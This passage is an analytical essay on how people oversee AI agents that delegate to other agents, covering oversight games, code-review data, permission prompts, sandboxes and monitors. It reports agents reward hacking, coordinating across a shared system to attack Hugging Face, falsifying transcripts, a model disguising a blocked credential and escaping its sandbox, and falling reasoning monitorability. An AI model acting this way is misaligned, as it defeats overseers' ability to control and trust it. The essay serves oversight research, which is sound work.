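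In Debate, more capable models were better judges, but they were no more successful at misleading judges when they were the debaters. In Backdoor Code, greater capability helped the attackers more than the inspectors, mainly because stronger models more often produced a backdoor that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect.

Engels and colleagues calculated the chance of success across several levels by multiplying the chances at each step. Suppose the final Houdini is 500 points above the first Guard in general ability, each general point adds one point in the game, and Guards have a 200-point advantage over an opponent of equal ability. A single step then succeeds 15% of the time. With two steps, each has a 43% chance, so both succeed 18% of the time. With three steps, each has a 55% chance, but all three succeed only 16% of the time. Adding steps narrows the gap at each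 one, which makes each more likely to succeed, but also adds another chance to fail. If the game favours Houdini when both sides are equally able, extra levels don't help.

With the best number of levels, they estimate these success rates for a gap of 400 points in general ability:

| Game | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

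The rates fall further as the gap widens. The estimate for Debate levels off at about 50%, much higher than the others, but a judge could be right that often by tossing a coin. At this gap, none of the four games gives the overseer much protection.

The percentages deserve less trust than the general pattern. The researchers played only single steps and calculated the rest from fitted lines. They told models to behave deceptively instead of testing models that had learned to, and most of the models, such as GPT-4o, are now old. The games also have little to do with divided work, because the Guard usually faces a complete argument or program rather than a set of parts.

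The multiplication also treats each step as independent of the others. In a real stack, the second overseer would have learned from the first what to approve. If the first can't recognise a certain kind of fault, the second may never learn to look for it, and a model higher up could exploit the same gap at every level.

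## How much do people oversee when agents delegate to agents?

The official can learn from her seventeen agents' records only if the harness keeps them and someone reads them. Parent agents usually receive only final answers, so a person or a separate monitor has to read the rest.

Claude Code keeps transcripts for 30 days by default, so if someone questions the erosion finding two months later, the official may have only the half page left. Nobody seems to have published figures on how often users open these transcripts. There is better evidence on how often people review code that agents write and how they respond when an agent asks for permission.

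### One engineer and a million new lines

Jarred Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes using AI agents to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and the translation took 11 days. Sumner was the only engineer supervising it. He used about 50 workflows, each a loop that divided one kind of job among many agents, with up to 64 agents working at once. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model he used, so this is an insider's account.

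Suppose he had read 4,000 lines a day, a generous pace for careful checking. Over 11 days he would have read 44,000 lines, which is about 8% of the original or 4% of the 1,009,272 lines the finished change added. If he had compared each passage in both languages, he would have covered about 3% of the combined text. At their fastest, the agents wrote 1,300 lines a minute, so they produced a full day's reading in about three minutes. Reading the whole change at 4,000 lines a day would take about 250 working days.

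Sumner relied mostly on other checks. Before the agents translated anything, he spent about three hours working out a translation guide with Claude, and he read the guide himself. He then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. During the full run, two copies of Claude reviewed each piece of work. They received only the change, without the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume it was wrong. The new version also had to pass Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks, on all six platforms. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running. He also read parts of the code alongside the original and checked whether the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies.

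When Sumner saw a repeated fault, he usually changed the instructions instead of the code. For example, some agents told to make the program compile replaced broken functions with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments defending these workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within a few hours. One person can correct thousands of pieces of work this way if the fault is common enough to appear in the few he reads.

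The translation introduced 19 known regressions, or things that used to work and then broke. The team has fixed them all, and the new version also fixes 128 older bugs. Most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. In one case, a reviewer comparing the two texts would have seen a faithful translation of a line that checked a condition and also did some necessary work. But Rust leaves lines of that kind out of the released program, so the work happened only in the version that developers use for debugging.

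Another regression came from a number that an agent had put in and marked as a placeholder in a comment. The placeholder reduced how many long file names the program could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272. A person could have suspected a problem without deep expertise, but only by reading that line.

A translation is also unusually easy to check, because the original defines the right behaviour and the tests already exist. The official has no earlier, correct verdict on her bridge to compare with the new verdict, and she doesn't have a million checks to run on it.

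### More work for the same reviewers

A much larger, company-wide study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of finished code changes per engineer within a year. The company reached it in the tenth month. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of changes as written by AI.

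The total number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives a rough picture of the change in workload:

| | Of every 100 changes before | Of the 310 that replaced them |
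|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed the change | 89 | 211 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| An AI tool reviewed it | 19 | 260 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

So people reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but the number that nobody reviewed grew ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved twice as many without commenting.

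He and colleagues found no sign that the company had started shipping worse code. Developers reversed no larger a share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures are coarse. They miss unnoticed faults and code that will be hard to maintain, and if the total number of changes grows, the number of reversals can grow without raising the share. Reviewers gave AI-written changes at least as much attention as comparable changes, writing about 9% more comments on them and taking about 20% longer to finish.

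This study doesn't record how many subagents each developer used. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) comes closer, with data on 2,135 public code collections from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the change's author reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI changes was typically 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when weighted by contributor, so a few very active contributors may explain it. For "fleet operators", people who run many agents, the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so the agents don't explain all of the difference.

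Public projects in general show a similar pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most changes made jointly by people and AI were closed without explicit review, and that changes from the developers least familiar with the code went through fastest. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises research in which many AI-written changes got no review, and automated agents did much of the reviewing that took place. People often steered the agent instead of examining its code independently.

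Reviewers are starting to delegate too. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 79% of developers used AI to understand a change or guide their review, 25% used it to decide which parts deserved their attention, and 14% had agents assign review work to other agents. People who follow an AI tool's advice on where to look are still reviewing, but they will probably never read the parts it leaves out.

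### Asking permission for each step

A harness can ask a person to approve each risky step instead of waiting until the work is finished. Claude Code originally did this before the agent wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users approved about 93% of the requests and were less attentive as the number of requests grew.

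Most of the requests may have been harmless, so the 93% approval rate doesn't by itself prove that users were careless. The share of harmful requests that users approved would be better evidence, but Anthropic doesn't give it. Delegation makes the loss of attention worse, though. If each of the official's seventeen agents asked for permission ten times, she would face 170 requests about tasks she had never assigned. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents should sometimes stop and ask for new authority, but this too protects her only if she considers each request properly.

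Anthropic responded with a sandbox, a closed-off environment for the agent. The agent can read files freely but can change them only inside its workspace, and by default it can't use the network. This reduced the number of approval requests by 84%, which would leave the official with about 27. Alternatively, an AI classifier can handle approvals. It blocks 0.4% of harmless commands but lets through about 17% of the actions in which an agent oversteps its task.

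Experienced users seem to have changed how they supervise agents. They approve requests automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. This could be better oversight than clicking through every request, since one well-timed interruption may matter more than many approvals. But the user has to notice that the agent is going off course, and Anthropic expects this kind of oversight to work less well when people run several agents at once.

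A sandbox can also hide what an agent does. Companies that tried another Anthropic product found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the agent's closed environment. Administrators can now collect activity logs, but Anthropic acknowledges that reading them afterwards doesn't replace watching the agent as it works.

### Are ordinary management methods enough?

The journalist Timothy B. Lee is more optimistic. In *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, published in Understanding AI in mid-2025, he argued that organisations can control agents with methods they already use for people. They can give each agent access only to what its task requires, record every change so they can undo it, test the work automatically, have an experienced person review it, and release it to a few users first.

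Lee thinks some of these methods work better on agents than on employees. An employee needs broad access because they do many different jobs in a week. An agent can have a fresh sandbox for every task, containing only that task's files, and if the result is poor, the user can delete that copy and start again. This is close to the argument for minimal context, with security as an added reason.

Lee was answering a warning from the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others that competition might force companies to cut back on costly human checks. He calls the warning a failure of imagination and says companies can have both control and the benefits of AI. He accepts that some companies will supervise their agents badly.

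The Bun translation supports much of Lee's argument. Sumner used recorded changes, extensive tests and an early release for volunteers, and most of the damage from the agents' mistakes was limited and easy to repair. Lee's experience with permission requests also matches Anthropic's data. He often didn't understand Claude Code's requests, got tired of approving its commands and gave it blanket permission for many of them. He concluded that sandboxes and reviews of finished work were better tools.

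At the company that He and colleagues studied, each reviewer had twice as many changes to review, and the share of changes with a written human comment fell by almost half. These figures fit less well with Lee's expectation that programmers would have more time for review once agents took over routine coding. The company had set a public target for output. He and colleagues recommend also setting one for review and deciding in advance which changes may go through without human review.

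The data don't show that competition forced the company to give up human review, so Lee may be right that an organisation can keep control if it is willing to pay for it. But the company was well funded and enthusiastic about AI, and it still let human review decline as the number of changes grew. Other organisations will probably do the same unless someone makes review a goal in its own right.

His argument also depends on working sandboxes. If an agent can affect nothing outside its sandbox, the user can ignore what it does there and judge only the result. That separation failed in July 2026 for a large group of agents at OpenAI.

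### When separate agents make contact

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well AI models could exploit known weaknesses in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had made contact through a shared internal system and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research (both research organisations), spent six days at OpenAI.

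Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the scoring worked.

The agents also began to delegate. One gave out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work traceable to this coordinator. In effect, the agents had built a task tree that no person had started. Together they reached several goals that the investigators think a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached. They succeeded partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the rest.

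Several ideas in the earlier sections assume that copies of a model can't communicate. Votes are independent only if the voters don't consult each other, and a fresh reviewer is useful because the writer hasn't influenced it. Minimal context limits only what a parent sends to a subagent. If two subagents can write to the same storage or reach the same service, they may exchange information that neither the parent nor the official sees.

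Failures to keep agents separate can also spread quickly. Of the 533 agents active on the shared board during the attack, more than 90% soon joined it. A developer who treated the agents as independent, and estimated the danger from the chance that any one of them would break the rules, would have greatly underestimated how many would join.

We shouldn't expect the same from the twelve bridge readers. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unusually persistent research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the investigators think the impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat. Most of the agents that OpenAI launched never joined the exchange. The incident is good evidence that separation can fail on a large scale, but it doesn't show how often separation fails in ordinary work. A developer who relies on separation should therefore test it and watch shared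 systems for messages that nobody asked for.

The investigation is one of the best-documented cases of people trying to oversee a large group of agents. OpenAI provided about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Three people couldn't read that much in six days, so they used AI agents to look for patterns and pick out passages for them. These agents, which often managed large nested trees of subagents, wrote well over a thousand pages.

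The investigators spot-checked what they could but say they had to defer substantially to the agents. They found errors that had gone unnoticed for some time and expect others remain. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. Because the analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, the investigators couldn't rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading, although they saw no sign of it. They believe a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but they couldn't have done the investigation in the time they had without the agents.

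Even a complete set of transcripts can be inaccurate. Agents had falsified some entries in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined. The cases they found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated purpose was to mislead the automated scorer, not people. But a harness that keeps records for oversight has to store them where the agents can't change them.

### Watching a sequence instead of a step

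Many safety checks judge one action at a time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why the company found this inadequate for a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A scanner detected an access credential and blocked the attempt, so the model disguised the credential. Each step could look acceptable on its own, even though the sequence was leading to an outcome nobody would have approved.

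Another time, the model was told to post its results only to an internal chat. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then published the results on a public website, as other instructions in its task specified. Earlier models had given up when they reached the same barrier.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions as it grows. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI tested it by replaying a small number of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed low in severity. It didn't publish a detection rate.

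With subagents, the sequence can be spread across several transcripts. Suppose one agent reads a private address in the bridge report, a second drafts a message, and a third sends it. A monitor that reads each transcript separately may find nothing wrong in any of them, so it would need to follow the task from one agent to the next. In one of the low-severity cases that OpenAI's safeguards missed, the model started a second coding-agent session inside its own with the usual approvals turned off, although it could have done the job with them on.

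How much a monitor can detect also depends on how much the agents write down. A model usually reasons in text before it acts, and its intentions are often easiest to see in this text, called its chain of thought. The agents in the July incident often wrote openly about cheating in their chains of thought, which helped the investigators understand what had happened.

That source may be getting less useful. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. Astra's model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" from earlier models in monitorability, the extent to which a model's reasoning reveals its misbehaviour. At most output lengths, Astra's monitorability was significantly lower than that of GPT-5.6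 Sol.

Astra may misbehave no more often than earlier models, but a monitor that reads its reasoning is less likely to detect misbehavior. In a task tree, the monitor therefore has to rely more on the agents' actions and on the instructions and answers they send each other. These messages can also be misleading. In the MONA experiment, the tone of the loan summaries conveyed the applicant's nationality.

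### What each kind of review leaves unseen

Sumner approved a plan, sampled the work, tested the result and relied on AI reviewers. The official could do the same with the bridge report, but she would miss different problems with each method.

| Form of review | What the official does | What she may not see |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the plan | Reads the division and the instructions before the agents start | What the agents actually do, and problems that appear only during the work |
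| Sampling parts | Reads three of the twelve readers' full records | Rare faults, and faults that involve parts she didn't choose |
| Reviewing the result | Compares the verdict with a load test | How the agents reached it, what else they did, and dangers the test doesn't cover |
| Relying on AI reviewers | Reads the faults they report | Mistakes the reviewers share with the writers, and anything they leave out |

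Approving a plan takes little time and can prevent a mistake from spreading to every part of the work. But the plan describes only what someone expected. About two minutes into the full Bun translation, agents began to interfere with each other's unsaved work, a problem that hadn't appeared in the three-file trial. Sumner noticed because he was watching the run, and he changed the instructions. If an agent can also divide its task again while it works, the official's approval covers only the divisions she has seen.

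Sampling is good for estimating how common a fault is but poor for finding a rare one. Suppose each of Bun's 19 regressions had been in a single line, and Sumner had read 44,000 of the million lines at random. He would have had about a 57% chance of reading at least one faulty line, but on average he would have read fewer than one of the 19. He might also have read the line that Rust leaves out of released programs and still approved it. The official should therefore choose some parts where an error would be serious, and pick the rest at random so that the agents can't predict which ones she will read.

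Reviewing the result works best when she has an independent test. It is riskier when agents can influence the test, as the OpenAI agents were trying to do. Harm may also occur before there is a result to review. If one reader sent the confidential report to an outside service, the verdict on the bridge could still be correct, and she could learn of the leak only from the record of the agent's actions. Even if every part passes review, the conclusion drawn from them together may be unsound.

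Of the four, only AI reviewers can keep pace with the agents, so a person's limited time may be best spent testing how reliable those reviewers are. The official could change a few figures in a copy of the report, for example by making the lorries in the load calculation four tonnes too light, and count how many changes the reviewers report. If they miss half, she knows not to rely on their approval. If they find them all, she learns something about how well they catch the kinds of error she thought of planting, but much less about whether they would catch a fault like the rusted bearings, which she would have to understand before she could plant it.

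## Would more capable models make these schemes short-lived?

Even if the official plants errors and finds that her AI reviewers catch most of them, she might have to start again when the next model comes out. Two changes could make her arrangement obsolete. Agents might stop dividing the work because one can do all of it, or they might keep dividing it in ways that nobody chose and few people can follow.

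If agents stop dividing the bridge report, the person overseeing the work gets one long transcript and a verdict instead of half pages that twelve engineers could check. If they keep dividing it but in a pattern that suits the model, she gets many parts to read but can't tell why they add up to the verdict. As single agents become more capable, the undivided transcript becomes more likely. Whether the parts stay readable depends mostly on how developers train agents to delegate.

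### What Christiano and Habryka expected

In 2023, when the best-known agents were experiments such as AutoGPT, which let GPT-4 set its own tasks, Paul Christiano argued that better language model agents might be good for safety. He meant agents built from model calls that each do something people understand and that exchange text people can read. At every step, the model would predict what a person would do or approve, so it would avoid sub-plans that people found unacceptable. With such agents, developers could also reach a given level of ability using weaker models, which he thought were less likely to hide aims of their own.

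Oliver Habryka, who runs the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, doubted that this structure would last. He knew of almost no task where dividing the work into readable parts worked better than a well-written prompt. He expected developers to get capable agents from end-to-end training, in which a model receives a reward for its final result and works out the steps itself. He considered this one of the worst ways AI systems could develop for anyone who wanted to inspect them.

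Some of their predictions were definite enough to score.

| Prediction in 2023 | Who made it | How it looks in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A 50% chance that dividing work among calls with limited context will clearly help about as much as written reasoning does | Christiano | True of some broad searches, false of most software work |
| End-to-end training will improve agents only marginally | Christiano | Wrong |
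| Agents trained this way will still divide tasks into pieces people understand, and use tools made for people | Christiano | Mostly right so far |
| Written reasoning will become a less faithful record of how a model reached its answer | Habryka | Probably right, given the fall in monitorability that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra |
| Agents could become as useful as people before anyone sees serious reward hacking | Christiano | Wrong for the agents that developers built |

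Habryka was right about the method, reinforcement learning. It has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and it also taught Kimi K2.5 and the agents in the crafting game to delegate. But these systems still divide tasks in a form that people can read, although neither was explicitly rewarded for legibility.

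Christiano's remark about reward hacking is harder to judge because "as useful as people" is vague. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was clearly serious reward hacking. By then, agents could do some software work that takes a skilled person many hours. But in tests that METR reported four months later, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff found none of them useful. So agents still lacked some ordinary professional judgement when the reward hacking happened.

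His reasoning, however, was about agents under no pressure to reach a measurable goal. Developers went on to train their agents on measurable goals, much as Habryka had expected. The failed prediction is therefore weak evidence against legible structure, but it strongly suggests that such structure does not protect people if the model inside it has learned to maximize a score.

### How much can one agent do alone?

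METR's time horizons are the best-known evidence that a single agent may soon be enough. According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), GPT-4 could, in March 2023, complete tasks that took a programmer about four minutes. By February 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours. Both figures are for a 50% success rate, and the task length has doubled about every four months.

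These tasks are also the kind that subagents handle worst. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task has to be a coherent unit that cannot be trivially split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Repairing a complex system counts as a long task if each fix exposes a fault that makes sense only to someone who knows the earlier fixes. As the time horizon rises, a single agent therefore takes over more of the tightly linked work that trees of agents do badly.

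Suppose an agent has a horizon of 16 hours, meaning that the longest task it completes half the time would take a person 16 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, after a year it is 16 × 2³ = 128 hours, or more than three working weeks. Suppose also that an organisation requires the agent to stop for someone to check its work after every piece that would take a person an hour. A task at the horizon then needs 128 checks instead of 16. At ten minutes a check, the checking time grows from less than three hours to more than 21.

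The checker also finds fewer faults for the effort she puts in. This table is based on Ord's original assumptions that the agent's failure rate stays constant during a task and that one faulty piece ruins the whole result.

| | 16-hour horizon | 128-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour pieces in a task as long as the horizon | 16 | 128 |
| Chance that a piece is faulty | 4.2% | 0.5% |
| Average number of faults in the task | 0.7 | 0.7 |
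| Pieces checked for each fault found | 24 | 185 |

Ord no longer assumes a constant rate, so the numbers are rough, but the direction is clear. After a year, the checker reads eight times as many pieces without finding more faults. She could return to 16 checks by asking for eight-hour pieces, but she would then have to judge a full day's work each time.

If a task doesn't grow, the longer horizon makes failure less likely, and the agent fails a 16-hour task about 8% of the time instead of 50%. The bridge report won't be any longer next year, so the official could keep her twelve checks at the same cost, but with fewer failures to catch, she would find it harder to persuade anyone to pay for them.

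All of this assumes the measured horizons are accurate, but there are good reasons for doubt. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was using in the summer of 2026. Its interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a gap equal to about 15 months of progress if horizons double every four months.

Multiplying the horizon by the same factor may not be equally hard at every length either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for an AI system hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Beyond half an hour, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling, so the finding casts more doubt on comparisons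 with early models than on the step from 16 hours to 128.

A larger problem is that METR's tasks are tidier than most work. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that METR scores its tasks automatically and that none involves working with other agents, as METR acknowledges. The horizon therefore doesn't measure how well a model would manage subagents.

Data from inside AI companies show models handling much shorter tasks than METR's chart does. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 essay by Naam, uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's tasks. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear requests and faulty tools. At the same success rate, METR's chart put Claude Mythos Preview at four hours early that year. Going from 16 minutes to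 four hours would take about 16 months at the usual pace, but Naam reports that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than that between June and October.

Part of the difference arises because METR times people who are new to the task, while an expert who already knows the project might need only a tenth as long. A tenfold difference doesn't fully explain Naam's gaps, which are 33-fold and 41-fold. If the company figures are closer to the truth, agents can't yet complete even one of the one-hour pieces at 80% reliability, and the large number of checks is further away than the benchmark results suggest.

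METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new evaluations, including the one that asked models to design evaluations. Newsroom America reports that in another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Dividing an unfamiliar question is probably more like designing an evaluation than fixing a program, because no test fails when an agent leaves barge collisions out of a bridge inspection. Agents may therefore learn to do nearly all the parts before they can be trusted to choose them, which would leave people a useful role in planning the work. Only two evaluations support this, though, and models have overtaken people on many other tasks once developers found a way to train for them.

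### What developers remove as models improve

With GPT-4, people often got better answers by adding "let's think step by step" to a question. Later models learned in training to reason that way, so the phrase became unnecessary. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* predicted that the instructions developers write for subagents would become unnecessary in much the same way.

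Epoch AI's main example was Anthropic's research tool, whose prompts gave some subagents fixed roles, such as searching or adding citations, and set how many to start. Epoch AI expected such rules to fade within a year or two, because the agent doing a task has more information about it than a developer who wrote a rule months earlier. With enough computation and trial and error, models would learn for themselves how many subagents to start, how to divide the work and how to avoid interfering with each other.

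The prediction about training came true quickly, with K2.5 and then with Gandhi and colleagues' agents, but fixed roles have lasted better than Epoch AI expected. Sumner and Cognition both kept writers and reviewers separate because they wanted the work to be questioned. A model that learns only from final results might drop the reviewer if reviews rarely change its score. Developers who care about checking may therefore give up the checking roles last.

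Epoch AI also named coding as a leading case for teams of agents, and believed that most economically valuable tasks could be divided without much shared context. The Bun translation fits that view, but Yuan and colleagues' coding tests don't. The share of tasks that can be divided this way is still an open problem, as Epoch AI called it.

If agents learn to coordinate instead of following fixed roles, the tree of subagents remains, but the official can no longer read the plan in a developer's prompt before the agents start.

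Competition pushes in the same direction. In a 2016 essay, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that AI agents, which act on their own, would displace "tool AIs", which only advise people. An agent doesn't have to wait for a person to approve and carry out each suggestion, and it can learn from the results of its actions. Customers may therefore prefer agents even if developers would rather build tools. Similarly, a developer who makes agents stop for checks, or divide work in ways people can read, may lose customers to a rival who does neither.

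The delay can be large. Suppose an agent works six times as fast as a person, in line with METR's remark that agents are typically several times faster on tasks they complete. It could finish the 128 hours of work in 21 hours and 20 minutes. With a ten-minute check after each one-hour piece, it spends as long waiting as working. If the checker works eight hours a day, the job takes more than five working days instead of under 24 hours. The agent could carry on while she checks earlier pieces, but then it may build a day's work on a fault she hasn't reached yet.

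Waiting does the most harm where AI progress itself depends on the work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes an 11-week METR investigation, published in November 2026. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. People were still in control and mostly used the models as research assistants, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

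Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence because it said the evidence could help competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). But if METR's estimate is roughly right, a company now loses nearly twice as much progress for each hour it waits for a person as it did in 2025.

### Why agents may go on dividing work

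Even with better models, running independent parts of a task in parallel is still faster, and it can also save memory. While a model writes, the computer stores intermediate results for every token in its context. Epoch AI notes that if one agent does five unrelated jobs in a row, the computer is still storing results from the first four during the fifth. If five subagents split the jobs, each needs memory only for its own.

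More capable models may also delegate more reliably, as GPT-5 seemed to in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but they seem to need delegation less. In Piriyakulkij and colleagues' tests, they gained less from it than smaller models did.

Limited context is a weaker reason to divide work than it was. Willison reports that on OpenAI's own "eight-needle" test of long contexts, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on texts of up to a million. The bridge report has about 200,000 tokens. In tests of this type, a model has to find particular passages, and finding page 118 is easier than realising that it undermines a footnote on page 190. Still, a developer who splits the report only because a model would lose track of it has less reason to do so now. But an agent that works for weeks will produce a record longer than any current context, so something will have to shorten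 or divide it.

The clearest evidence of how much this matters comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the agent has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter version.

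| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

The best scores were therefore 62.7%, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9%, at about $19,000. On the games Astra solved both ways, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter and finished 3.66 times as fast.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains a similar result for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output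 tokens.

These comparisons didn't involve subagents, so they don't test whether dividing work helps. But they show that what a model has in its context can change its score by more than 30 points, so developers have reason to keep designing harnesses, even for very capable models. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%, though this is the maker's own figure.

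But the improvement came from giving one agent more of its own history, which is close to the opposite of minimal context. Astra with the Standard harness was rather like a subagent, since it had to continue from a short set of notes. It had the advantage of having written those notes itself, while a subagent has to rely on what its parent chose to pass on.

The higher-scoring harness was worse for oversight, because ARC Prize can't read the reasoning it preserves. The notes in the Standard harness are visible but take some effort to follow. Astra invented a shorthand for its plans, such as `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`, which lists changes to two mechanisms in one of the games. Someone who knew the game could decode this, but if the first agent wrote to its readers about piers and bearings in the same style, the official would need a key. Compaction may account for part of the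 36-point difference in scores at maximum effort, but the difference still suggests that a developer who insists on a readable record may give up a lot of performance.

### Could oversight survive the change?

One response is to divide and supervise the work only during training. In 2023, Christiano proposed distilling such work back into the model, with rewards that depend on an overseer's approval of each action, as in MONA. The finished model would work at full speed without a tree of subagents, so its developer would be less likely to fall behind rivals.

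Christiano thought this approach had a much better chance of competing than plain imitation of the supervised answers. He also saw a good chance that it would still fall short and that developers would have to reward real outcomes in some form. The official would get a verdict without the half pages, and she would have to trust that other people had supervised the model well on other reports, because she couldn't see that supervision herself.

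Developers could keep the half pages by rewarding legibility, adding a bonus to the training reward when a person who reads only the instructions and answers can explain why the verdict follows. How much accuracy this sacrifices depends on how much better illegible divisions work. If chapters and strange bundles lead to the right verdict equally often, even a tiny bonus will make the model choose chapters, with almost no loss of accuracy. If the bundles work much better, only a large bonus will make it choose chapters, and it will reach more wrong verdicts as a result.

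Trained agents have so far produced readable divisions without any bonus for clarity, which suggests that adding one would sacrifice little performance for now. Now is a good time to add it, before training finds divisions that work better but are harder to understand. But the bonus would teach the model to satisfy the people who rate clarity, and its messages could still carry hidden information, as the loan summaries in the MONA experiment did.

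A rule that bound every developer would remove the competitive disadvantage. During the 2023 exchange, one participant wanted to outlaw advanced reinforcement learning. Christiano replied that enforcing such a ban would require closely monitoring every use of AI and would still leave plenty of reward hacking, while a limit on model size would be easier to enforce. Another participant warned that a single country that broke such an agreement might become the world's leading economy within ten years.

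Legibility would be even harder to enforce, because inspectors would have to judge whether people could follow thousands of different task trees. A simpler rule could require developers to keep every instruction and answer that agents exchange, store these records where the agents can't alter them, and let outside auditors open any they choose. The rule wouldn't make the division of work readable, but it would let auditors discover when people can't follow it.

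Political support for common rules has grown, but most of the rules do not exist yet. In 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down together. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not, The Indian Express reports. In December, Amodei made a five-part proposal for legislation, according to thezvi's *AI #197*. Auditing requirements are slowly developing through state laws and agreements with the White House. For now, each company decides how much access an organisation like METR gets, Mother Jones notes.

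A scheme that lasts only a year could still be worth having if that turns out to be the year that matters. Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, now thinks there is a one in three chance that AI able to overthrow a government will exist within a year if nobody slows down. He was speaking as a private citizen in an interview summarised in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He expects that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. He hopes AI systems will find the solution themselves while progress is at its fastest.

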